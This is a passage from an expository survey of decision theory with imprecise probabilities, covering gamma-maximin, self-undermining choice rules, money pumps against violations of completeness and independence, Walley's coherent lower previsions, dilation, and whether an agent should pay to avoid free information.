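An agent that uses gamma-maximin scores each option by its lowest value across the models, so it always reaches a decision except in exact ties. Its preferences therefore have no gaps to exploit. At the dealer's second square, the farmer would keep B, whose lowest value is 4, and refuse A-minus, whose lowest value is 3. She would also refuse to pay in the Precaution pump, because paying lowers the worst case of a crop she can keep for free.

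Gamma-maximin also guarantees a minimum expected value. If she takes contract Z, her expected value is 4 under every model she considers plausible, whereas X or Y might be worth nothing. This guarantee matters most when a low result would be ruinous. The rule also yields a definite preference for known odds, which unanimity only permits.

However, securing the floor can mean giving up a large gain. Gamma-maximin would choose Z over a contract worth 1,000 under one forecast and 3.9 under the other. A plan's floor also protects the agent only if the agent carries out the plan. The naive agent in the urn example does not, and its floor falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

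Judging decisions separately can also defeat the purpose of caution. The lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view* describes two bets. An agent that maximises expected utility would never decline both, whatever its probabilities. For some sets of models, however, gamma-maximin requires an agent to decline both, while E-admissibility and maximality only permit it. Chandler and Mahtani showed that a gamma-maximin agent can avoid the mistake in Elga's case by looking ahead.

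### Would an agent choose its own rule?

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, thinks that examples of this kind prove too little. A rule that does badly in one sequence of choices might do better elsewhere, and weighing its successes against its failures requires a decision rule. Pettigrew therefore uses each rule to choose among rules. The agent does not know which decision it will face, and compares ways of deciding by the results they would bring. A rule is self-undermining if it forbids the agent from deciding as the rule requires. Pettigrew argues that such a rule cannot be correct, because it cannot be irrational to follow the correct theory of rationality when doing so takes no resources and the agent makes no errors.

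Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, apply the test with Ellsberg's urn. The agent will face one of two decisions, each with a probability of one half:

| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision: bet on red | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| First decision: bet on black | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| Second decision: bet on red or yellow | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
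| Second decision: bet on black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Gamma-maximin selects the bet on red in the first decision and the bet on black or yellow in the second. Averaged over the two decisions, this strategy is worth £5 and the opposite strategy is worth £6, whatever the colour of the ball. So if the agent could instruct a broker before learning which decision will arise, gamma-maximin would require it to tell the broker to choose the opposite of what it would choose itself. The agent cannot solve this problem by looking ahead to a second bet, because it will face only one.

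E-admissibility and maximality permit both bets in each decision, so an agent could follow the £5 strategy without breaking either rule. But both rules reject it as a strategy chosen in advance. They are not self-undermining in the way gamma-maximin is, because they also permit better strategies. They do, however, reject many of the strategies an agent could follow while obeying them in each decision.

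If the agent treats the decision it will face as independent of the colour of the ball under every model, E-admissibility permits only strategies that maximise expected utility under the same model in every decision that might arise. Maximality can be more lenient. Suppose the first decision has a probability of only 10 per cent. The popular strategy is then worth £6.33, and for every composition of the urn some other strategy is worth more, so E-admissibility rejects it. But no single strategy is worth more for every composition, so maximality permits the popular strategy, as it permitted Z. When the agent has precise probabilities over a wide enough range of decisions, maximality also permits only strategies that follow a single model.

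Choosing at random among permitted options often fails the test as well. This is why Pettigrew concluded more harshly in a 2023 draft that all three rules undermine themselves. There, a tie-breaker unrelated to the options' values settled any choice a rule left open, and maximising expected utility with the midpoint of the agent's probabilities was then better than the rules according to every model. The 2025 paper treats such tie-breaking as only one way of using a permissive rule.

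An agent that passes the test may therefore have to choose one model and act on it in every decision. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far this differs from adopting one of several reasonable probability functions. The agent would still regard the options as incomparable, so slightly improving one of them would not settle which is better. Pettigrew and colleagues also acknowledge doubt about whether this coordination is worthwhile, since the agent will face only one of the decisions it coordinates.

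## Which axiom is safer to drop, completeness or independence

Gamma-maximin gives up independence, while unanimous preference gives up completeness. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) asked which kind of theory behaves better over a series of choices, where "ordering" means a complete and transitive ranking. According to the *Editors' Note* to the replies, Seidenfeld would give up ordering and adopt Levi's theory, McClennen would give up independence, and the economist Peter Hammond would keep both.

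### Planning to gamble, then taking the million

In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The same people may prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair is an 11 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and nothing otherwise, so independence forbids this combination of preferences.

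Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, puts these preferences into a decision tree. An event has an 11 per cent chance of happening. The agent can take a ticket that pays $10 for certain, plus $1 million if the event happens, or it can wait. If it waits and the event happens, it chooses between $1 million and the 10/11 chance of $5 million. The best plan at the start is to wait and then gamble, but after the event the agent prefers the certain million. A naive agent therefore waits and takes the million if the event happens. Either way, it ends up with $10 less than the ticket would have paid.

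A sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the million, so it takes the ticket and the $10. Seidenfeld needed a different kind of example to show that foresight is not enough.

### Swapping one option for an equally good one

Rabinowicz illustrates Seidenfeld's argument with a two-branch tree. On the upper branch, if the event happens, the agent chooses between $1 million and the gamble. The lower branch costs $10, and if the event happens, the agent chooses between the gamble and nothing. The agent knows that it would take the million on the upper branch and the gamble on the lower one. It takes the lower branch because, even after paying $10, it prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

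If we replace the gamble on the lower branch with an amount of cash that the agent values equally, say $650,000, that branch offers an 11 per cent chance of $650,000. This is clearly worse than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, so the agent takes the upper branch. Exchanging one option for an equally good one has changed the agent's plan. Seidenfeld considers this incoherent, although the agent has not suffered a sure loss.

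McClennen replied that this argument begs the question. An agent that violates independence already denies that replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery's value unchanged, so it has no obvious reason to accept the same principle for later choices.

Seidenfeld then tried to prove the principle from assumptions that a sophisticated agent should accept. Suppose an agent is offered two plans and a third that is worse than either. The first two differ only at one later choice, where one takes option o and the other takes an equally good option o′. The agent may take either option when it reaches that choice, so by backward induction both plans are acceptable at the start. If the agent chooses by a single ranking, it must value the two plans equally.

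Rabinowicz objects that this depends on what the agent expects to do when two options tie:

- If it will keep to whichever plan it adopts, it can carry out either one. It prefers the plan to gamble to the plan to take $650,000, so only the plan to gamble is acceptable.
- If it will pick at random, it cannot count on carrying out either plan.
- If a plan counts as available whenever the agent might carry it out, both plans lead to the same random pick and are equally good. But a plan's value then depends on which other options are available at the later square, so the agent no longer has the fixed ranking of plans that the proof requires.

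Seidenfeld answered that the proof applies only to agents with stable preferences, and Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, tried to meet this objection by clarifying what stability means. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice* (2010) concludes that future choices between tied options are the crux of Seidenfeld's argument, and that the argument is more persuasive than its critics had realised. Ties also cause difficulty in Siniscalchi's account of sophisticated choice. Its main condition does not cover them, because in almost all standard models a version that did would bring back a form of the sure-thing principle and so rule out the popular bets on Ellsberg's urn.

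### Hammond's case for keeping both axioms

Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* summarises his 1988 argument for completeness and independence. The argument starts from a principle he calls consequentialism, which requires that if two decision trees make the same consequences available, the agent's behaviour must allow the same consequences in both. Hammond also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in part of a tree as it would if that part stood alone, and that its behaviour covers every finite tree.

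The gaps in the farmer's preferences violate these assumptions. If she chooses directly among A, B and A-minus, she is not allowed to take A-minus. But if the dealer offers the same three results through two swaps, and she treats the second square as a fresh choice, she can end up with A-minus. Her behaviour therefore allows different consequences in the two cases, even though the same ones are available. Hammond shows that an agent avoids such mismatches in every tree only if it has a complete and transitive ranking.

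The argument for independence uses trees in which chance comes before choice. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. In one tree, it chooses between X and Y if an event with probability p happens, and gets Z otherwise. It would choose X, so it faces a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. In a second tree, it chooses before the event between that lottery and the same lottery with Y in place of X. The two trees offer the same lotteries, so it must choose the one with X here too.

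Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, confirms that one requirement on sequential choice supports completeness and a different one supports independence. An agent can therefore reject either requirement without rejecting the other.

Hammond's principle is so strong that the probabilities in the trees must all be positive, because allowing zero would imply that the agent is indifferent among all lotteries. Hammond says that the argument does not really justify expected utility, but shows that its critics should explain how to choose in decision trees. According to a 2026 online post, also titled *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, he regards a paper he published in 2022 as an advance on the 1988 argument.

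### Why unanimity survives the arrival of news

The farmer's unanimous preferences pass the part of Hammond's test that concerns chance. The proof that she can keep to an undominated plan uses a formula that applies to any two plans, f and g, that give the same results unless an event E happens. Under each model, the difference in their value is the probability of E times the difference given E. So if every model gives E a positive probability, she prefers f to g before learning that E has happened exactly when she prefers it afterwards.

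Unanimity depends only on which option each model favours, not by how much. Suppose that after the agent learns E, f is ahead of g by 1 under the first model and behind by 3 under the second. If the models gave E probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the differences before the agent learned E were +0.9 and −0.3. An agent that always weighted the models equally would prefer f before learning E and g afterwards, while an agent that requires unanimity would have no preference at either time.

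Faro and Lefort note in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) that economists had long treated the link between model-by-model updating and dynamic consistency as a kind of "folk theorem". A model that gives E zero probability complicates this link, because it ranks f and g equally before the news and so can prevent a strict preference that all the other models would support afterwards.

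Unanimity also passes Seidenfeld's substitution test. If two options are equally good under every model, swapping one for the other at a later choice node doesn't change the plan's value under any model, because the difference is the probability of reaching that node times zero.

But Seidenfeld's principle applies only when the agent is indifferent between the options. At the dealer's second square, the farmer may choose either B or A-minus, yet replacing B with A-minus turns an undominated plan into a dominated one. She is not indifferent between the two, so the principle does not apply, but she still needs a way to choose.

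Dropping completeness avoids conflicts between preferences at different times, but the agent then needs a further rule for choosing, and some rules can bring back part of the problem. Levi's security test, for example, made the farmer's choice depend on which contracts were available, so the case for Levi's theory is stronger without that test.

### Rectangular sets of models

An agent that uses gamma-maximin can remove its reversals by changing its set of models. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses an example about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In the example, experts agree that the chance of a low response is one third. They put the chance of a medium response anywhere between one sixth and one half, and the remaining probability on a high response. Policy f pays 10 if the response is low or high, and policy g pays 10 if it is medium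 or high.

Policy g is worth 6.67 under every model, while f could be worth as little as 5, so the government selects g under the worst-case rule. Suppose the government first learns whether the response is high. If it is, both policies pay 10. If it is not, the updated chance of a low response is between 40 and 67 per cent, so f is worth at least 4 and g at least 3.33, and the government now selects f.

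The reversal happens because the original models link two judgements. A model that makes "not high" more likely also makes a medium response more likely once the government learns that it is not high. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of the models' probabilities for the news and their probabilities after the news. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the worst-case rule is dynamically consistent if the set is rectangular. Adding the missing combinations gives these results:

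| Policy | Lowest value, original set | Lowest value, rectangular set | Lowest value after "not high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| g | 6.67 | 4.44 | 3.33 |

With the larger set, the government selects f both before and after the news.

However, the experts had agreed that the chance of a low response was one third, and the larger set allows anything from 20 to 56 per cent. Policy g no longer has known odds, so the agent has lost its reason to prefer it. The unanimity rule also approves fewer choices, because g was better than a certain 6 under every original model but is not under some of the added ones. The paper proposes adding only as many models as the smallest rectangular set requires, and considers the loss of agreement appropriate for a precautionary rule.

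Faro and Lefort also combine unanimity with a worst-case rule, but they accept the reversals. Their agent takes a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every model. They use this and some milder conditions to derive the worst-case rule with model-by-model updating. They argue that an agent's preferences should be dynamically consistent when they are based on hard evidence, but not necessarily when it forms them only because it must choose. This is reasonable for a single choice, but a government that follows the rule can plan for g and end up with f.

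Adam Dominiak, Peter Dürsch and Jean-Philippe Lefort published a laboratory version of Ellsberg's urn experiment in 2012. After participants received new information, their choices ignored outcomes that were no longer possible more often than they followed their earlier plans.

### Which news does the agent expect?

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, thinks the usual charge of inconsistency rests on a mistake about what agents plan for. An investor is considering a company testing a drug. The drug has a one-third chance of regular performance, and she does not know how the remaining two thirds divide between good and bad performance. The standard argument assumes that she expects to learn only whether the performance is bad. But she might think the company could announce the full result, or nothing at all.

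Suppose she thinks she may either learn whether the performance is bad or hear nothing. She could then choose one bet if she learns that it is not bad and the other if she hears nothing. Whichever bet she prefers at the start, she would choose it in at least one of the situations she planned for. Hill argues that dynamic consistency requires only this.

Hill proves that if the agent expects exactly the news in the theorist's tree, dynamic consistency requires her beliefs to have a form equivalent to rectangularity, which rules out the popular preferences in Ellsberg's problem. This gives economists a reason to use rectangular sets when they are confident they have described the agent's situation correctly. But it also means that an agent who believes an announcement about which report will arrive cannot keep those preferences and be consistent in Hill's sense. A critic may find it odd that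 the schedule of reports affects the agent's beliefs about the drug.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein criticised models of ambiguity aversion in 2009, partly because such agents sometimes refuse free information. In the climate example with the original models, a government that learns nothing selects g, which is worth 6.67. If it will learn whether the response is high, it expects to end up with f, whose value at the start could be as low as 5. It would therefore give up as much as 1.67 to avoid finding out.

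Siniscalchi replies that a sophisticated agent can reasonably avoid the news, because doing so also removes a later choice that it expects to make badly by its present standards. Hill argues that an agent refuses information only if accepting it would interfere with other information the agent expects, so the information is not free. Dropping completeness does not always solve the problem either. Under inertia, the farmer who held the left-hand box was also willing to pay to keep both boxes closed.

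Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, question two premises of the argument for independence, decision-tree separability and reduction. Reduction requires an agent to value a plan as it would value a single gamble with the same results. They suggest that people may care about chances for their own sake, so that a half-chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Such people can have reasons to reject both premises. This defence covers people who value fair or known chances, but not every agent that violates independence. Etchart (2002) also argues that agents that violate independence can be dynamically consistent once one gives up assumptions that the usual arguments leave unstated.

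### A pump that works on strict preferences

Gustafsson defends independence in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* and in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. One of Rabinowicz's trees shows how an agent with Allais's preferences can end up paying for what it already has. Suppose it owns a ticket that gives it the 10/11 chance of $5 million if the 11 per cent event happens. A dealer announces two offers:

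1. The agent can pay $10 now to make the ticket impossible to exchange.
2. If it does not pay and the event happens, it can exchange the ticket for $1 million.

The agent could keep the ticket for free by refusing both offers. But it knows that it would accept the second, because it prefers the certain million to the gamble. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. It would rather pay $10 and have a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so it accepts the first offer.

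Rabinowicz points out that a sophisticated agent can defend this choice. Keeping the ticket for free would be better whatever happened, but the agent could not have carried out that plan. McClennen's resolute agent could, but only by refusing $1 million that it would prefer at the time. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld likewise argue in *Decisions Without Ordering* (2012) that agents need independence to avoid a sequential Dutch book, a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

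This pump is harder to escape than the Precaution pump against the farmer. Both rely on backward induction, but in this one the agent strictly prefers the choice the pump requires at each step. To make the farmer pay, Gustafsson must also assume a rule of caution that the farmer's unanimous preferences do not imply.

The pump does not require completeness if the agent's preferences reverse, as they do in the Allais paradox. But an agent can also violate independence without a reversal, by preferring X to Y while having no preference between the lottery that gives X with probability p and the one that gives Y with probability p. This agent may refuse to pay at the first offer, because it does not rank the ticket it would keep against the lottery it expects to end up with.

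If the agent's preferences are complete, it must either be indifferent between the two lotteries or prefer the one with Y, reversing its preference for X over Y. If it is indifferent, the dealer can create a reversal by making Y slightly better, as long as the agent still prefers X to the improved Y and values a lottery more when one of its prizes improves. The dealer can then run the pump by charging a small enough fee. With completeness, the pump therefore also works on agents that violate independence without a reversal.

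## Sure loss, coherent prices and what learning does to agreement

The tests for exploitability so far have been based on an agent's preferences between options. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published a theory based on the prices an agent will accept. Miranda explains its two basic terms in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price at which an agent is disposed to buy it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which the agent is disposed to sell it.

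Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and the agent's models assign heads probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.8. If the stakes are small enough for utility to be proportional to money, the agent buys the ticket for less than 10 cents and sells it for more than 80 cents, because the expected gain is then positive under every model. It does neither at prices in between. The theory leaves open what it does at exactly 10 or 80 cents, where the expected gain is zero under one model. For an agent with a single model, the buying and selling prices are the same.

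### Prices that cannot lose for certain

In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for a green ball, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. The contestant is willing to pay €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second. Buying both costs €10,500, but together they pay at most €10,000.

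An agent's prices avoid sure loss if no combination of trades at those prices has this result. Let f₁, …, fₙ be any gambles the agent might buy, with repeats allowed, let P(fᵢ) be its buying price for each, and let ω be the outcome. For finitely many outcomes, the condition is

max over ω of Σᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − P(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The formula means that whatever the agent buys at its own prices, at least one outcome leaves it no worse off. The same holds for sales, because selling a gamble is the same as buying its opposite.

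Prices avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution gives every gamble an expected value no lower than the agent's buying price and no higher than its selling price. If such a distribution exists, no trade at these prices has an expected loss under it, so no combination of trades can lose money in every outcome. Conversely, if no combination of trades loses money in every outcome, such a distribution exists. This follows from the same separating-surface argument that gave the weights behind an undominated plan. Here the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the distribution's probabilities.

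No distribution fits the contestant's prices. The first price makes sense only if green is at least as likely as black, and the second only if black is more likely than green.

Coherence is a stronger condition than avoiding sure loss. An agent's prices are incoherent if some of them commit it to a better price than one it has stated. Suppose the agent buys $1 tickets on heads at 10 cents but sells $1 tickets on tails only for 95 cents or more. Buying a heads ticket for 10 cents gains 90 cents on heads and loses 10 cents on tails. Selling a tails ticket for 90 cents has the same results, so the agent should be willing to do that too. Its stated prices are therefore incoherent, even though they avoid sure loss.

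Prices are coherent exactly when each buying price equals the lowest expected value among the distributions that fit all the prices. The same calculation gives the least an agent must be willing to pay for something new. Suppose the contestant lowers the second price to €4,000, and the host then offers a third prize that pays €2,000 for green, €3,000 for red and €4,000 for black. Among the distributions that fit the first two prices, 20 per cent green and 80 per cent red gives the third prize its lowest expected value, so the contestant must be willing to pay up to €2,800 for it.

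### What the conditions leave out

An agent can be coherent without ever making a useful trade. If its models include every probability of heads from 0 to 1, it will pay nothing for a ticket worth $1 on heads and will sell one only for the full $1. According to Miranda, Walley considered coherence necessary for rationality but too weak to characterise it fully.

An agent can also meet the conditions and still miss a sure gain when the prices on offer lie between its buying and selling prices. Suppose one dealer sells tickets on heads for 40 cents and another sells tickets on tails for 40 cents. The agent with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 for heads refuses each ticket, because it pays at most 10 cents for heads and 20 for tails. But one ticket of each kind would cost 80 cents and pay $1 for certain.

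If the two tickets were sold as a package, coherence would require the agent to buy it. The buying price of a package can be higher than the sum of the buying prices of its parts. Here the package's buying price is 100 cents, while the buying prices of the separate tickets add up to 30 cents. But coherence does not require the agent to buy the tickets one at a time, just as it allows an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets.

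### Today's price and tomorrow's

An agent can also state a price today for a bet that is called off, with all money returned, unless some event E occurs. Miranda distinguishes this contingent price from the updated price, which the agent would accept after learning only that E occurred. Walley's updating principle requires the two prices to be equal.

If the agent pays μ for a gamble f on these terms, its expected gain under model p is

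p(E) · (E_p[f | E] − μ).

If every model gives E a positive probability, the highest price acceptable under all of them is the lowest value of E_p[f | E] in the set. This is a case of Walley's Generalised Bayes Rule. An agent that updates each model by Bayes' rule therefore has the prices that the updating principle requires.

An agent whose later prices do not match its earlier ones can lose money for certain. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the farmer's season is wet. Her two forecasts put the chance of a wet season after a dry seasonal report at about 31 and 3 per cent. Today, she will therefore sell the ticket for 31 cents, with the sale called off unless the report is dry. Suppose that she always stops trusting the report when it is dry, and will then pay 41 cents for the same ticket. A dealer who knows this can buy the ticket from her today for 31 cents and, if the report is dry,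 sell it back to her for 41.

This costs her 10 cents if the report is dry and nothing if it is wet. To make the loss certain, the dealer also sells her a side bet today. It costs 2 cents and pays 8 cents if the report is dry. She accepts because her two forecasts put the chance of a dry report at 26 and 74 per cent, so the bet's expected payout is more than 2 cents under both.

| | Dry report | Wet report |
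|---|---|---|
| Sells the ticket for 31 cents, buys it back for 41 | −10 | 0 |
| Side bet | +6 | −2 |
| Total (cents) | −4 | −2 |

The dealer profits because the agent's later buying price is above her earlier selling price. If the agent's later prices were 10 cents to buy and 20 cents to sell, the dealer would earn nothing by trading the ticket back and forth, although those prices would still violate the updating principle. The principle is therefore stricter than necessary to prevent this loss.

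The rules for coherent prices at a single time do not imply the principle. *Quantum mechanics* (2016), a paper that derives the axioms of quantum theory from rules for rational betting, points out that updated beliefs are strictly still present beliefs, because they describe what an agent now accepts on the assumption that E occurs, not what it will believe afterwards. The paper therefore adds strong temporal coherence, a requirement from Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda's *Probability and Time* (2013). It requires the agent's future beliefs to equal its present conditional beliefs. Nobody can then combine the agent's prices from different times into a deal that might cost the agent something and could never benefit it.

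Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, object that people rarely know today what they will believe later. They may learn things they could not have listed in advance, and they may change their minds just by thinking more about old evidence. Troffaes and Goldstein treat future beliefs as uncertain and start from a weaker principle of Goldstein's, that if you are sure you will prefer U to W at some later time, you should not strictly prefer W to U now.

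Even this weaker principle requires an agent with precise probabilities to expect that its later estimate of a quantity will be at least as accurate, in mean squared error, as any other figure it will know by then. Troffaes and Goldstein do not consider the principle a universal requirement of rationality, since someone may expect to forget things or to change in personality. They also note that several versions of it are equivalent for an agent with precise probabilities but differ for one with a set of models. *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions* develops the approach further, modelling future beliefs directly as random quantities.

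Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, argue that in settings without causal effects, temporal coherence implies that an agent should prefer one action to another if it prefers that action both given that an event occurs and given that it does not. The converse can fail for an agent with several models, which may prefer one action now but have no preference after learning that the event occurred or after learning that it did not.

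### News that divides the models

Learning can widen an agent's range of probabilities. In a horse race that Miranda describes, the agent's prices imply that horse A has a 10 to 30 per cent chance of winning. If the agent learns that horse C will not win, the range for A becomes 20 to 55 per cent. In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied a more extreme effect called dilation, in which an agent's range widens whatever it learns.

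Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and every model gives heads a probability of 1/2. The agent knows little about last night's weather in a distant town. Its models give rain any probability r from 0.1 to 0.9, and all treat the coin as independent of the rain. A friend who knows both facts will say only whether they match, which means either heads and rain or tails and no rain. Under each model,

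P(match) = r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2,

P(heads | match) = (r/2) / (1/2) = r,

P(heads | no match) = ((1 − r)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − r.

Whatever the friend says, the probability of heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9, because the models disagree about what the answer means. A match suggests heads if rain was likely and tails if it was unlikely.

Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads is on sale for 45 cents. Before the friend speaks, the expected gain is 5 cents under every model. After either answer, it ranges from −35 to 45 cents across the models, so the agent declines the ticket because buying it has an expected loss under at least one model.

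Dilation does not violate the updating principle. Even before the friend speaks, the agent would pay only 10 cents for a ticket that is called off unless there is a match, and only 10 cents for one that is called off if there is a match. Together, the two tickets are equivalent to the ordinary ticket, for which it would pay 50 cents. As with the tickets on heads and tails, the agent would pay more for the two together than the sum of what it would pay for each alone.

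### Should the agent pay not to look?

The agent can compare these policies before its friend speaks:

| Policy | Expected gain if rain has a 10% chance | Expected gain if rain has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever the friend says | 5 | 5 |
| Buy only after "match" | −17.5 | 22.5 |
| Buy only after "no match" | 22.5 | −17.5 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

If an inertial agent hears the answer before it can buy, it will never buy. Having the 5 cents is better under every model, so the agent should be willing to pay up to 5 cents to keep its friend quiet.

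Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a result by Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. For an agent with a single model, whichever option is best without the information is still available afterwards, so choosing the best option after each possible answer does at least as well on average. But this argument assumes that the agent uses the same model to assess the information and to make the later choice. Under the model that gives rain a 90 per cent chance, the answer would raise the expected gain from 5 cents to 22.5 if the agent used that model alone to decide. Not hearing the answer is better under that model only because the agent's later choice also requires another model to agree.

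In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele describe a conflict between two compelling claims, that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. They show that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under plausible decision theories, and they identify the treatment of sequential choice as a key factor. In the coin example, a resolute agent can listen to the friend and buy the ticket anyway, so it has no reason to pay to avoid listening. An agent that cannot keep to a plan does better by its own standards if it pays, and better still if it can buy the ticket before the friend speaks. Because of inertia, it then won't sell the ticket for less than 90 cents, whichever answer it hears.

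A third response is to hear the answer but ignore it when deciding. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with a set of models is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information, and that this avoids dilation. Here, the agent buys the ticket whatever the answer is, which gains 5 cents under every model.

However, the agent should remember what it heard, because if it later learns that it rained, it can infer from a match that the coin landed heads. Suppose a weather report will arrive while the ticket is still on sale. The agent can wait for the report and buy only if it then knows that the coin landed heads. This plan has an expected gain of 27.5 cents under every model, so paying the friend to keep quiet would be a mistake.

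Ignoring information is not a general solution either. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) compares it with other ways of updating and finds that, for some sets of models, no method satisfies every desirable condition.

Hill denies that such information is really free, and gives an exact condition for when a dynamically consistent maximin agent will always accept it. The set of models the agent has after accepting must lie within the set it would have after declining. Suppose the drug investor already expects to learn whether the drug's performance is regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it is bad. She should always accept if she would learn this in addition to what she already expects to learn, but she may have reason to refuse if she would learn it instead.

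The coin example can violate Hill's condition. Suppose the agent expects either answer to leave the probability of heads anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Consistency in Hill's sense then requires its set to include every combination of these later probabilities once it agrees to listen. The probability of heads would range from 0.1 to 0.9 even before the friend speaks, so the agent would have to give up its belief that the coin is fair.

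### When evidence brings agreement

More evidence often brings the models' probabilities closer together again. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, and the agent's two models give the 80 per cent bias probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds of that bias by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Once there have been three more heads than tails, the models give it probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.996. The agent's buying price for a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss lands heads has risen from 32 cents to about 76.

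Whether learning produces agreement depends on the set of models the agent starts with. Suppose it includes every starting probability strictly between 0 and 1. However many heads come up, some models started so close to 0 that the tosses barely move them, so the agent's buying price stays at 20 cents. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can also appear asymptotically in some models that use sets of probabilities. An agent can therefore have coherent prices and update every model correctly, yet never reach the agreement it needs to act.
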